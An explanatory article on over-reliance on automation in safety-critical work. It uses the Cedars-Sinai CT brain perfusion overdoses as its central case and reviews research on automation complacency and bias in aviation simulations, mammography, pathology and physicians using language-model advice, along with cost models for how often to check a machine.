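# Over-Reliance on Automated Systems in Safety-Critical Settings and the Role of Interface Design

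## What over-reliance on automation means, shown in one accident

Over-reliance on automation means accepting, or leaving unchecked, what a machine or program does when it is wrong and the user could have found out. Researchers have studied it mostly in work where an uncaught mistake can injure or kill, such as flying, medicine, navigation at sea and driving. Much of the argument concerns interface design, meaning what a screen displays, what it fills in beforehand, and when it makes the user stop. These issues all arose in a series of brain scans at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, a large hospital in Los Angeles. The hospital and the scanner's manufacturer later gave quite different explanations of the accident.

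The scanners were computed tomography (CT) machines, which build a picture of the inside of the body from many X-rays. For a brain perfusion scan, staff inject the patient with iodine, which shows up on X-ray, and the machine images the same region for 45 to 60 seconds so doctors can follow the blood. Doctors order the scan for suspected strokes, often to decide whether to remove a clot. Each scan runs from a protocol, a stored set of instructions that fixes settings such as the X-ray energy, tube current and timing. Scanners arrive with protocols that the manufacturer has validated.

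In February 2008 Cedars-Sinai replaced the factory perfusion protocol on its scanner with its own. Its doctors believed this would give them more useful data on disrupted blood flow, according to *Hospital error leads to 206 radiation overdoses* (Los Angeles Times, 2009). The new protocol gave patients about eight times the expected dose, delivering 3 to 4 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation) to the head instead of the expected maximum of 0.5 Gy (Casey, *FDA issues radiation alert after CT brain perfusion overexposure*, 2009). In *Unforgivable medical errors, revisited* (2010), on the blog Respectful Insolence, the surgeon David Gorski likened the dose to two sessions of radiotherapy for breast cancer. Because the scanner stored the protocol, it repeated the higher dose in every perfusion scan, but other kinds of scan were unaffected.

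This went on for 18 months, partly because more radiation produces a clearer image, as David Brenner of Columbia University told the Los Angeles Times, so a radiologist looking at the results would have had trouble spotting the problem. Hair loss and reddened skin appeared within six weeks of a scan, by which time many patients had presumably gone home. In August 2009, one patient told the hospital about losing hair in patches. Cedars-Sinai stopped its perfusion scans, went through its records and contacted 206 people, and only then learned that about 40% of them had lost hair.

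The count later rose to 260, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Cedars finds more patients exposed to excess radiation*. Of the additional patients, 47 had died before the hospital began contacting patients. Officials attributed these deaths to the patients' illnesses, not the radiation. About a fifth of the 260 had received radiation directly to the lenses of their eyes, which raises the risk of cataracts.

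### The default setting

The hospital blamed "a misunderstanding about the embedded default setting applied by the machine" and said this default differed from the one for a regular brain scan (Brice, 2009, *Custom CT protocol exposes Cedars-Sinai patients to excessive dose*). It did not say which setting. Radiologists elsewhere emailed each other guesses, and some suspected that the hospital had raised the tube voltage.

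A New York Times investigation in the summer of 2010, quoted at length in Respectful Insolence, gave a fuller account. The scanners, made by General Electric (GE), had a feature that automatically adjusts the dose to the patient's size and the part of the body. GE presented the feature as a way to reduce radiation, but combined with certain settings for image clarity, it raised the dose. Neither the technologists who ran the scans nor the radiologists who supervised them appear to have known that this could happen.

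Automatic exposure control is meant to reduce the radiation dose, but it can raise it because it sets the radiation to reach a chosen image quality. The user chooses how much noise, or graininess, to accept in the image, which GE machines express as a number called the noise index. The scanner takes a quick preliminary view to measure how much radiation the patient's body absorbs, then sets the tube current needed to meet the noise target. A lower noise index means more current and a higher dose, according to slides on the website of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). Small patients get less radiation than large ones when the target is sensible, but a strict target gives every patient a high dose.

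Perfusion scans need a less strict image-quality target than ordinary diagnostic head scans, because doctors are tracking iodine through the brain over many exposures and a rough picture is enough. If staff carry the stricter diagnostic target over to a perfusion scan, the patient receives unnecessary radiation on every exposure. This account is a reconstruction, since the hospital never spelled out the steps, but it fits what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, told scanner makers after its investigation. In its *Letter to the Medical Imaging Technology Alliance Regarding CT Recommendations* (2010), the FDA warned that staff could mistake diagnostic-quality settings for the lower ones that perfusion needs, and that automatic control could raise the dose above that of manual operation if nobody checked the values behind it.

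Patient Safety Solutions, in *Radiology Again…But This Time It's Really Radiology!* (2009), suggested that staff may also have expected the scanner to return to the original protocol after each use, but it kept the new one.

### The number on the console

Before every scan, the CT console displayed two figures that could have revealed the overdose. These were the volume CT dose index, a measure of radiation output that the scanner calculates from its settings, and a second figure that also accounts for the length of the scan. GE faulted the hospital's technologists for failing to notice the dose levels on their screens.

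To notice the unusual dose, a technologist had to pick it out on the display and know what it should have been. Patient Safety Solutions pointed out that the dose was one item among many and that the system did not use a change of colour or sound to mark unusual values. The 0.5 Gy in the FDA's first alert could not be compared directly with the console reading. The FDA's *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2010) clarified that this figure referred to the peak skin dose under the hospital's old protocol, which is a different quantity from the index on the console. The figure was also not a limit. The FDA declined to name a maximum dose because patients and scanners differ, and proposed that each hospital choose its own alert level, with 1 Gy on the index as a reasonable figure.

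After February 2008, the high figure was normal for that protocol at Cedars-Sinai, so a conscientious technologist who compared a patient's figure with one from the previous week would have found nothing odd.

The same gap turned up at Los Angeles County-USC Medical Center, where two patients received overdoses on a Toshiba scanner. County health officials concluded that the technologists were not paying attention to dose levels. The dose information was on the monitor, but the technologists "had not been trained to observe or track" it, according to a state notice of violation that the Los Angeles Times quoted in *Two more hospitals report CT scan radiation overdoses*.

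### Blame and the FDA's findings

GE maintained from the start that the scanner had "no malfunctions or defects" and that a hospital should check any new protocol against the validated ones supplied with the machine. Cedars-Sinai replied that GE's trainers, over several visits, had never mentioned that a feature for lowering the dose could raise it, and that the manuals did not describe the feature as having limited value for perfusion scans. GE conceded the limited value when the New York Times asked, because a perfusion scan stays on one area and so gives the feature little variation in thickness to adjust to. California's health officials found that the changed settings had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", according to California Healthline's *State Report Faults Cedars-Sinai for CT Scanner Error*.

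These statements are compatible. GE's is true in a narrow sense, because a scanner that correctly runs a bad protocol has not malfunctioned, even though it can still harm the patient.

The FDA's legal findings mostly favored the manufacturers. By 26 October 2010, the agency knew of approximately 385 patients at six hospitals who had been overexposed on GE and Toshiba scanners. Its inspectors found no violations at either company and no evidence that either had helped change the hospitals' protocols in ways that caused the overdoses. They also found that the scanners did not overexpose patients when hospitals followed the manufacturers' specifications. However, County-USC and Bakersfield Memorial Hospital, where 16 patients received excess radiation, had both told the Los Angeles Times that they used Toshiba's own protocol. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's findings, and the FDA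 did not explain the discrepancy in its update.

The agency was less forgiving about the design. It asked the manufacturers to explain their default values better, gather all dose information in one place, and add a pop-up notice before any scan with an expected index of 1 Gy or more, telling the operator that the patient might suffer cataracts, skin injury or hair loss. GE and Siemens scanners already had passwords to keep staff from altering master protocols, but hospitals often left them switched off, the radiologist Elliot Fishman told Diagnostic Imaging. The industry later made a dose check part of a common standard, and GE offered it as a free update to more than half of its installed scanners, AuntMinnie reported in *GE meets Smart Dose standard*.

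Warnings to hospitals worked less consistently. Patients at Cabell Huntington Hospital in West Virginia were still receiving overdoses after the FDA's 2009 alerts, according to AuntMinnie's *CT brain perfusion patients overradiated at W. Va. hospital*, although the hospital said the doses were within the normal range for complex imaging.

### The terms

*Automation* is a machine or program that does work or makes judgements that would otherwise be left to a person. The exposure control is automation because without it a technologist would choose the tube current. A *decision aid* is automation that recommends or warns but leaves the action to a person. The FDA's proposed pop-up is a decision aid, since the technologist can read it and scan anyway.

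Under the definition given at the outset, technologists who ran perfusion scans without looking at the dose index were over-reliant if they could have discovered the problem. GE and Cedars-Sinai mostly disagree about whether they could have. GE's position is that they could, because the number was on the screen. The hospital's is that staff had no reason to look, because nobody had explained what the feature might do. The definition needs this condition because, without it, every hidden fault in a machine would count as a failing of the person using it.

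*Under-reliance* is the opposite mistake, rejecting or ignoring automation when it is right. Cedars-Sinai arguably began there. The hospital set aside the factory protocol, which the FDA later judged to give reasonable images at a reasonable dose. "At a small hospital, you are not going to try and out-think GE," the radiologist Thomas Dehn told the Los Angeles Times. Overriding a protocol is common, and radiologists most often do it to use less radiation, so the decision was not reckless on its face. Still, the accident involved both mistakes, because the staff rejected settings that were right and then left wrong ones unchecked for a year and a half.

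An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. The technologists' failure to catch the overdose fits this well, as no warning appeared. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. A value already filled in on the scanner's screen works much like a recommendation, though the scanner made none explicitly. A technologist who accepted such values while the dose index beside them was several times the factory protocol's figure would be making a commission error.

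At Cedars-Sinai, omission and commission errors are hard to tell apart, but they need different fixes. An alarm addresses an omission error by supplying the missing signal. Someone making a commission error already has the contradicting information in view, and may disregard another item on the screen too.

### Four readings of the accident

People who study such accidents disagree about the main danger, and the Cedars-Sinai case offers some support for each view. Those most concerned with human attention would say that the staff had stopped checking a machine that was usually right, either by monitoring it too little (automation complacency) or by giving its output too much weight (automation bias). Those who regard most reliance as reasonable would answer that trusting the scanner was sensible, since a stored protocol is rarely wrong and rechecking each one takes time that stroke patients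 do not have. Critics of the interface would blame a default that raised the dose inside a feature meant to lower it, and a display on which an eightfold overdose looked like any other number. Those who worry most about repetition would say that the original slip was ordinary, and that the scale of the harm came from a common-cause fault, in which one setting was repeated on 206 patients by the first count and 260 by the second before anybody noticed.

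## The view that people stop checking machines that are usually right

Pilots and accident investigators blamed mishaps on complacency for years before anyone measured it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence. Raja Parasuraman and other psychologists, including Dietrich Manzey, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, went on to argue that the main danger in automation lies in human attention. They hold that people with several tasks look less and less at the one a machine handles well, and so miss the machine's errors. They call this automation complacency when someone is monitoring a machine, and automation bias when someone is weighing a decision aid's advice.

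### Watching an engine monitor

Parasuraman and colleagues had 40 people do three tasks at once in a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants tracked a moving target by hand, managed the aircraft's fuel, and monitored engine gauges. A computer routine also monitored the gauges to detect and deal with engine malfunctions, but it missed some, and participants had to spot those themselves. Each person completed four 30-minute sessions.

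The automated routine that monitored the gauges caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some participants. For others, it alternated every ten minutes between a high share and a low one. Participants with the steady routine detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those with the alternating routine. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants caught nearly every failure with either routine.

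These comparisons rule out some simpler explanations. People with nothing else to do caught almost all of the failures, so the gauges were readable and people knew what a failure looked like. People with the alternating routine had the same workload and still caught most failures, so three jobs were not too many. The groups doing all three jobs differed in what they had learned to expect from the routine.

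The steady routine was good for some participants and poor for others, so the 33% includes people whose routine regularly missed malfunctions. This doesn't fit the usual summary, that people stop checking machines that are usually right. The experiment is better evidence about the effect of consistency than about the effect of quality. People may look again when a routine's performance changes, but stop noticing a constant rate of failure, even a high one.

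A more serious objection is that the routine failed far more often than equipment in a real cockpit, where a crew may go years without seeing a particular system fail. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, gave each participant only one failure to find. Among people who were also doing other tasks, fewer caught it when it came late in the session than when it came early. A single failure is closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, although no laboratory session can reproduce months of trouble-free use.

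Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, then tested whether people missed failures because of where the gauges were. In the earlier experiments the gauges sat towards the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks in the middle. When the gauges were moved to the centre, people monitoring an automated routine of constant reliability still missed its failures. This is a problem for the view that the interface is to blame, but the researchers changed only the position of the gauges, and nothing on the screen drew attention to a failure in either layout.

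The technologists at Cedars-Sinai worked in similar conditions. They had to position, inject and watch a possible stroke patient, so reading the dose figure was one job among several, and it had presumably never revealed a problem.

### Students with and without an aid

The 1993 experiment compared two kinds of automation, so it could not show whether people miss more with automation than without it. Skitka and Mosier's research programme took up that question. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes five studies. In the first, 80 undergraduates worked with a simulated flight display, half of them with an automated monitoring aid and half without.

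The screen had four parts. In one, students used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol lined up with a moving circle, which took most of their attention. In another, a square crossed a map, and students pressed a button each time it passed a marked point, as if radioing their position. The third part had four gauges, and students had to press a button when a needle entered a red zone. The fourth part showed messages from the aid, which announced events and recommended responses. Students without the aid saw no messages there.

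Each student flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes. The flights included 100 events that required a response: 22 points on the map, 22 occasions when three gauges went red together and 56 when a single gauge did. The aid failed to announce six of these events, and on six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka counts this as 94% reliability on each measure. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could miss events or give faulty instructions, and that all the other instruments were always accurate.

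Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka counted any response, even a wrong one, as noticing the event, so students did not react at all to the events they missed. These are omission errors in the strict sense, and because the unaided students saw the same gauges and maps, the aid is the only plausible cause.

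The commission errors were more striking. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen and they knew it was always right. About 23% followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The students underestimated the aid. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure for both was 94%. They still relied on it too much when it was wrong, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the problem.

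Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the others. In Skitka's averages, aided students gave about 11 more correct responses than unaided ones on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly (83.03 against 71.85). Subtracting these figures from the totals gives about six fewer for aided students on the other 12 events. If those rates held, the aid would have had to go wrong on about a fifth of all events before students did better without it.

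That calculation treats every event as equally important, as the score did. A late position report and an unnoticed engine failure would each count as one event, although only the second could bring down an aircraft. A simulation that weights all errors equally cannot show whether an aid that improves the average is worth its errors, because that depends on which events the aid gets wrong.

In Skitka's study, students with the aid and students without it tracked the circle equally well, rated the task as equally difficult and reported equal effort. This is harder to explain on the attention view, because if the aid let students pay less attention to the gauges, they would most likely have paid more to the joystick. Skitka's explanation is that the aid did not free enough mental capacity to make a difference. Students may also have watched for messages instead of scanning the gauges.

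Skitka distinguished two ways someone could end up following a wrong instruction. A student might act on the message without looking at the gauges, which Skitka calls a short-circuited analysis. Or a student might look, see that the gauge contradicted the message, and follow the message anyway. The flight simulation recorded button presses and joystick movements but not where students were looking, so it could not show which had happened. The distinction matters because making a gauge easier to see would help only the first student.

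### The attention model

For years researchers studied complacency and automation bias separately, the first mostly in people supervising a machine and the second in people receiving advice from one. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), combined the two in one model centred on attention.

The model starts with a person's tendency to watch a particular system closely or loosely. This tendency depends partly on how reliable and consistent the automation is and how much it does without help. It also depends on characteristics of the person, such as their general attitude to technology and their confidence in their ability to do the task.

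Whether people stop checking a usually reliable machine depends on what else they have to do. Someone with a single task will usually watch the automation however much they tend to trust it, because there is nothing else to look at. Someone with several tasks has to divide limited attention among them, and gives more to those that will go wrong if neglected and less to the automated task, which seems to need less.

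The person then checks the underlying information less often, or only in part. Sometimes the person looks straight at a contradicting reading but doesn't take it in, as a driver thinking about something else can look at a road sign without reading it.

Most of the time, not checking has no consequences because the automation is right. The person has saved effort and seen no harm, so they check a little less the next time and give more attention to other things. This is how the model explains why the problem grows as people gain experience with a good system.

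The loss of attention only matters when the automation fails. Failing to raise an alarm leads to an omission error, and giving a wrong recommendation leads to a commission error. Someone who notices the failure will trust the system less and start checking again, at least for a while. Someone who doesn't notice may take the episode as more evidence that the system works. At Cedars-Sinai, nobody noticed for 18 months, so each overdose looked like another successful scan.

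Parasuraman and Manzey do not regard this as laziness. A lazy person would neglect the gauges even with nothing else to do, but participants in the 1993 experiment neglected them when other tasks needed their attention. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Some of the critics who think most reliance is reasonable want to drop the word "complacency" because it still sounds like an accusation.

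The review similarly claims that automation bias affects both experts and teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. If so, telling staff to be more careful would not help much, since the students in Skitka's experiment were clearly warned and most of them still followed wrong instructions. The claim about training is strong, though, and later studies of training and accountability complicate it.

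The model describes what influences attention, but it doesn't predict how many failures a given person will miss, and it has no standard for how much checking would have been enough. It also relies heavily on competing tasks, which are not always present when people follow bad advice. Reviewing earlier work in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have also found automation bias in people with only one task. They suggest that the difficulty of verifying the automation's output may itself be a cause. Much of the recent evidence comes from medical experiments in which a doctor considers one case at a time with no other task.

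### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

A 2023 experiment brought these ideas into the debate about medical AI. Radiologists grade mammograms, or breast X-rays, on a standard scale called BI-RADS, based on how suspicious the image looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

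The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. Dratsch and colleagues call it a "purported" system, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice labeled as AI and did not measure the quality of any actual model.

When the suggestion was correct, experience made little difference. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the images correctly, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were also much more likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was, an error that in practice could lead to needless further tests.

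Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. This is a large effect for a setting with no joystick or second task to divide attention. It supports the claim that experts are not immune and suggests another cause. A number on the screen may influence a radiologist's impression of the image before that impression has fully formed.

The size of the drop is less certain than it appears from the numbers. The radiologists had a suggestion for every reading, so nobody knows how many of the 12 images they would have misjudged on their own. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which is a poor record for a system that a hospital would use. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or studies with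 limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

The evidence of benefit in the same field is much stronger. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Among 105,934 participants, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by about 44%. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, a sign of missed cases, were no more common with AI.

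The two results are compatible. The trial measured how the whole arrangement performed with a real system, while Dratsch and colleagues looked only at what happens when the advice is wrong. Radiologists could accept most of a system's mistakes and still find more cancers overall if it made few mistakes and caught many cancers they would have missed. Skitka's students showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

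Long use of automation might also reduce people's ability to check, not just their willingness. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of patients before their clinics began to use AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. If the drop is real, the attention model is incomplete, because doctors who do check may miss more than they used to.

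### Advice from language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, give doctors a reasoned answer in fluent prose instead of a grade or an alarm. A wrong answer can be harder to dismiss when it comes with an argument. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary from NEJM Clinician, calls this a "fluency trap".

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

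About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the recommendations. Those given the error-free version scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given the version with planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. If the whole loss in reasoning scores came from the three cases with planted errors, it was about 28 points on each of them, and larger among the physicians who read the bad advice.

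Every participant in the trial worked with ChatGPT and took the course, so the trial shows how much worse participants did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not the net effect of having a chatbot or whether the course helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, planted errors in recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Physicians who also saw on-screen accuracy cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, so physicians using a newer model still had room to improve.

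Doctors do not always defer to a chatbot. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to physicians' scores (76% with it and 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. Under-reliance was the larger problem there, and urging doctors to be more sceptical would have made it worse.

A third trial examined both errors in the same doctors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a question-answering tool that searches medical texts and cites its sources. In their study with doctors, it ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model whose weights are free to download. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the tool's answers and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answers, and decided whether to change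 their own.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the tool's response. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where a physician was right and the tool was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times, or about 65%. When the physician was wrong and the tool was right, the physician switched to the tool's answer about 64% of the time. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were exercising judgement and not simply deferring to the tool.

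That judgement depended heavily on the citations. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the tool's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. Apparent support also made physicians more willing to accept correct answers, raising acceptance from 34% to 77%.

The study made these physicians assess the sources before giving a final answer, so they did not neglect to check. Their checking failed because the system that made the mistake had also selected the sources. In the flight simulations, by contrast, the gauges were independent of the aid and always correct. The comparison between supported and unsupported answers needs some caution because it rests on the physicians' own ratings. Physicians already persuaded by the wrong answer may have been more likely to see support for it in the sources.

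### Pathologists, nurses and the question of how often machines err

In a recent experiment, Rosbach and colleagues studied pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope and often have to estimate what percentage of the cells in a sample belong to a tumour. The estimate matters because some genetic tests are unreliable if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years of experience, judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged them again with estimates from an image-detection model based on the FCOS design. They had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

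The researchers chose a real model with realistic faults, which was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one common kind of DNA test requires that level. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, an expert who was originally right moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate from the model. The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the model's help, but by the 25% standard its advice corrected only 29 answers, fewer than the 38 it made wrong.

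Some of those 38 changes might have happened without the advice. The task is difficult, and an expert who judges the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes reach a different judgement. The study had no group that made both judgements unaided, so there is no way to know how many of the changes happened for this reason.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the experts moved towards the model's figure. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

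$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees a suggestion of 20% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.51 on a version of this measure that always stays between 0 and 1. The average rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one.

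A sensible person would give roughly half the weight to an independent adviser of similar skill, so a weight of about a half is not by itself evidence of bias, although people usually give human advisers only about 0.3. The experts also moved towards the model when its estimates were poor, though less strongly, which does suggest bias. There were 19 wrong switches both with and without a time limit, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the model somewhat less, as in the mammography experiment.

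Nurses also showed a gap between what they thought of a machine and how they responded to it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short fictional cases each. Each case included a diagnosis and recommendation that the researchers had drafted with GPT-4. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it had been correct.

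They accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about 16% of the correct ones. They trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, so they had some sense of which ones were bad. But they often accepted them anyway, just as Skitka's students followed an aid they believed to be less reliable than it was.

This was a small pilot study. The researchers recruited participants through a paid online panel and did not verify their credentials. They also counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true acceptance rate may have been higher. The advice was wrong more often than it was right, and participants found this out case by case, yet they accepted half of the wrong advice. They cannot have done so because long experience had taught them to expect the system to be right. Many may have found the text plausible,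 or accepted it because they had no better answer of their own.

Most of the recent experiments also test whether people can resist bad advice when it is common. The advice was wrong in 12 of 40 mammograms, three of six cases in the Pakistani trial and 11 of 21 in the nurses' study. The attention view is mainly about rare errors, and it predicts that people will catch a smaller share of them as machines improve. Better models will make errors rarer. On Chanda and colleagues' benchmark of multiple-choice dermatology questions, their tool answered 93.0% correctly when it ran on GPT-5, so a doctor using that version might see one wrong answer in 14.

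A large pathology trial comes closer to testing what happens when errors are rare. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung samples with and without help from a model called PulmoFoundation. They changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's output in 0.6% of observations, and in 0.2% they had clearly adopted an error by the model. Both figures are far below the 7% in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, but they are shares of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right, so they don't show how often pathologists followed wrong advice. A rate of 0.2% could mean that the model was wrong in 10% of cases and pathologists followed one error in 50, which would be excellent checking, or that it was wrong in 0.4% of cases and they followed half of its errors.

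## The view that most reliance on good automation is reasonable

Neither interpretation of the lung pathologists' 0.2% shows how much checking would have been enough. Some researchers think the lack of such a standard undermines most claims of complacency. They argue that a sensible person with other work to do will check a machine less often if it rarely fails, and that missing a failure is evidence of complacency only if we know how often the person should have checked.

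*Attention and Complacency* (2000), by the psychologist Neville Moray and the systems engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki, argues that counting missed failures cannot distinguish a neglectful monitor from an ideal one. Participants in the 1993 engine-monitoring experiment missed many failures, but nobody had worked out how often a person with two other tasks ought to look at the gauges. Even an ideal monitor would have to look away from the gauges to do the tracking task, and would miss some failures as a result. To identify complacency, researchers have to record where people look and compare how often they check the gauges with the best possible rate. People who check less often than that are complacent, and people who check more often are sceptical.

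Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word on moral grounds. They wrote that calling someone complacent blames them for missing a signal, when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, quotes the passage in its article *Complacency*.

### What a check costs

Finding the best rate of checking would mean weighing the work of checking against the failures it catches. As a hypothetical example, suppose an aid fails once in 1,000 cases, and a check takes 30 seconds and catches half of the failures. Checking all 1,000 cases takes eight hours and 20 minutes and catches half a failure on average, so catching one failure takes nearly 17 hours of work.

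A check is worth making when

$$p \times c \times H > k$$

where *p* is the chance that the aid has failed, *c* is the share of failures that a check catches, *H* is the harm of an uncaught failure and *k* is the cost of the check. If staff time costs $60 an hour, one check costs 50 cents and 1,000 checks cost $500. The harm per failure then decides the matter.

| Harm of one uncaught failure (invented) | Harm that 1,000 checks prevent, on average | Cost of 1,000 checks |
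|---|---|---|
| $200, such as a form that someone must redo | $100 | $500 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | $500 |
| $10 million, roughly what US agencies count for one death | $5 million | $500 |

Never checking the aid is sensible in the first row but reckless in the last. If each failure costs $10 million, checking is worth the cost until the aid fails less than once in ten million cases.

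Checking has drawbacks besides wages. The 30 seconds may come from another patient, and the checker can be wrong. Suppose the checker mistakenly overrules the aid in 1% of the cases where the aid is right. Then 1,000 checks introduce about ten new errors and remove half of one. If the new errors are as harmful as the old ones, checking makes things worse however grave the harm is, because raising *H* increases both the harm added and the harm prevented. This is the best argument for the view in high-stakes work, but it depends on how accurate the checker is. The calculation also treats each failure as separate, and a check is worth much more where one fault repeats, as it did at Cedars-Sinai.

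For a process that runs continuously, such as an engine, a failure goes on doing damage until somebody notices it. If someone looks every *T* hours, a failure lasts *T*/2 hours on average before it comes to light. With *λ* failures per hour and damage of *h* per hour, the cost per hour is approximately

$$\frac{k}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}$$

and the interval that makes this smallest is

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{\lambda h}}$$

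If the engine fails once in 1,000 hours, an unnoticed failure does $1,000 of damage an hour and each check costs 50 cents, the best interval between checks is one hour. A person who follows this schedule perfectly will still leave the average failure running for half an hour, and an investigator who sees only that half hour may well call it complacency. If the damage were 100 times greater, the best interval would be six minutes. If failures were 100 times rarer, it would be ten hours. It is rational to check a more reliable system less often, but cutting checks in proportion to reliability goes too far. The best interval grows with the square root of reliability, so a system that turns out to be 100 times more reliable should be checked a tenth as often.

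The tradeoffs in real work are harder to quantify than those in the formula above, but *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model that assigns penalties to the ways people divide their attention among several tasks in a flight simulation, one of them automated. The model's best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Reliability does matter in the formula above, and the difference presumably comes from how the model sets its penalties.

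When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, the results partly supported both sides. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. Complacency is supposed to grow as people get used to a system that works, so it should have made their monitoring less efficient.

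### The dispute over "complacency"

Moray and Inagaki wanted to measure complacency better, but the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel doubted that there was anything to measure. Their paper *Human factors and folk models* (2004) uses automation-induced complacency as its main example of a folk model, an everyday notion about the mind that passes for a scientific one. They made three criticisms of such models.

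The first is that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into smaller things that researchers can measure. Saying that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent explains little if the evidence for their complacency is that they missed the warning. The second is that nothing could prove the idea wrong, because a crew is called complacent if it misses a failure and not complacent if it catches one. The third is that people apply such ideas to situations they were never meant for.

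Accident reports offer considerable support for these criticisms. Aerossurance's list of complacency cases includes a police helicopter crew that passed up chances to land as conditions worsened and an army inquiry into a parachuting death, neither of which was about monitoring a machine. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch sorted track-worker accidents and near misses back to 2005 by contributing factor and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them. A factor found in so many cases does little to explain why any particular one happened.

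Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant quoted by Aerossurance, suggests asking instead whether people failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. A technologist who knows that a scanner might be wrong once in 1,000 scans, and decides to get on with the next patient, has made a judgement about risk. It may be a bad judgement, but telling that person to pay attention would not address it.

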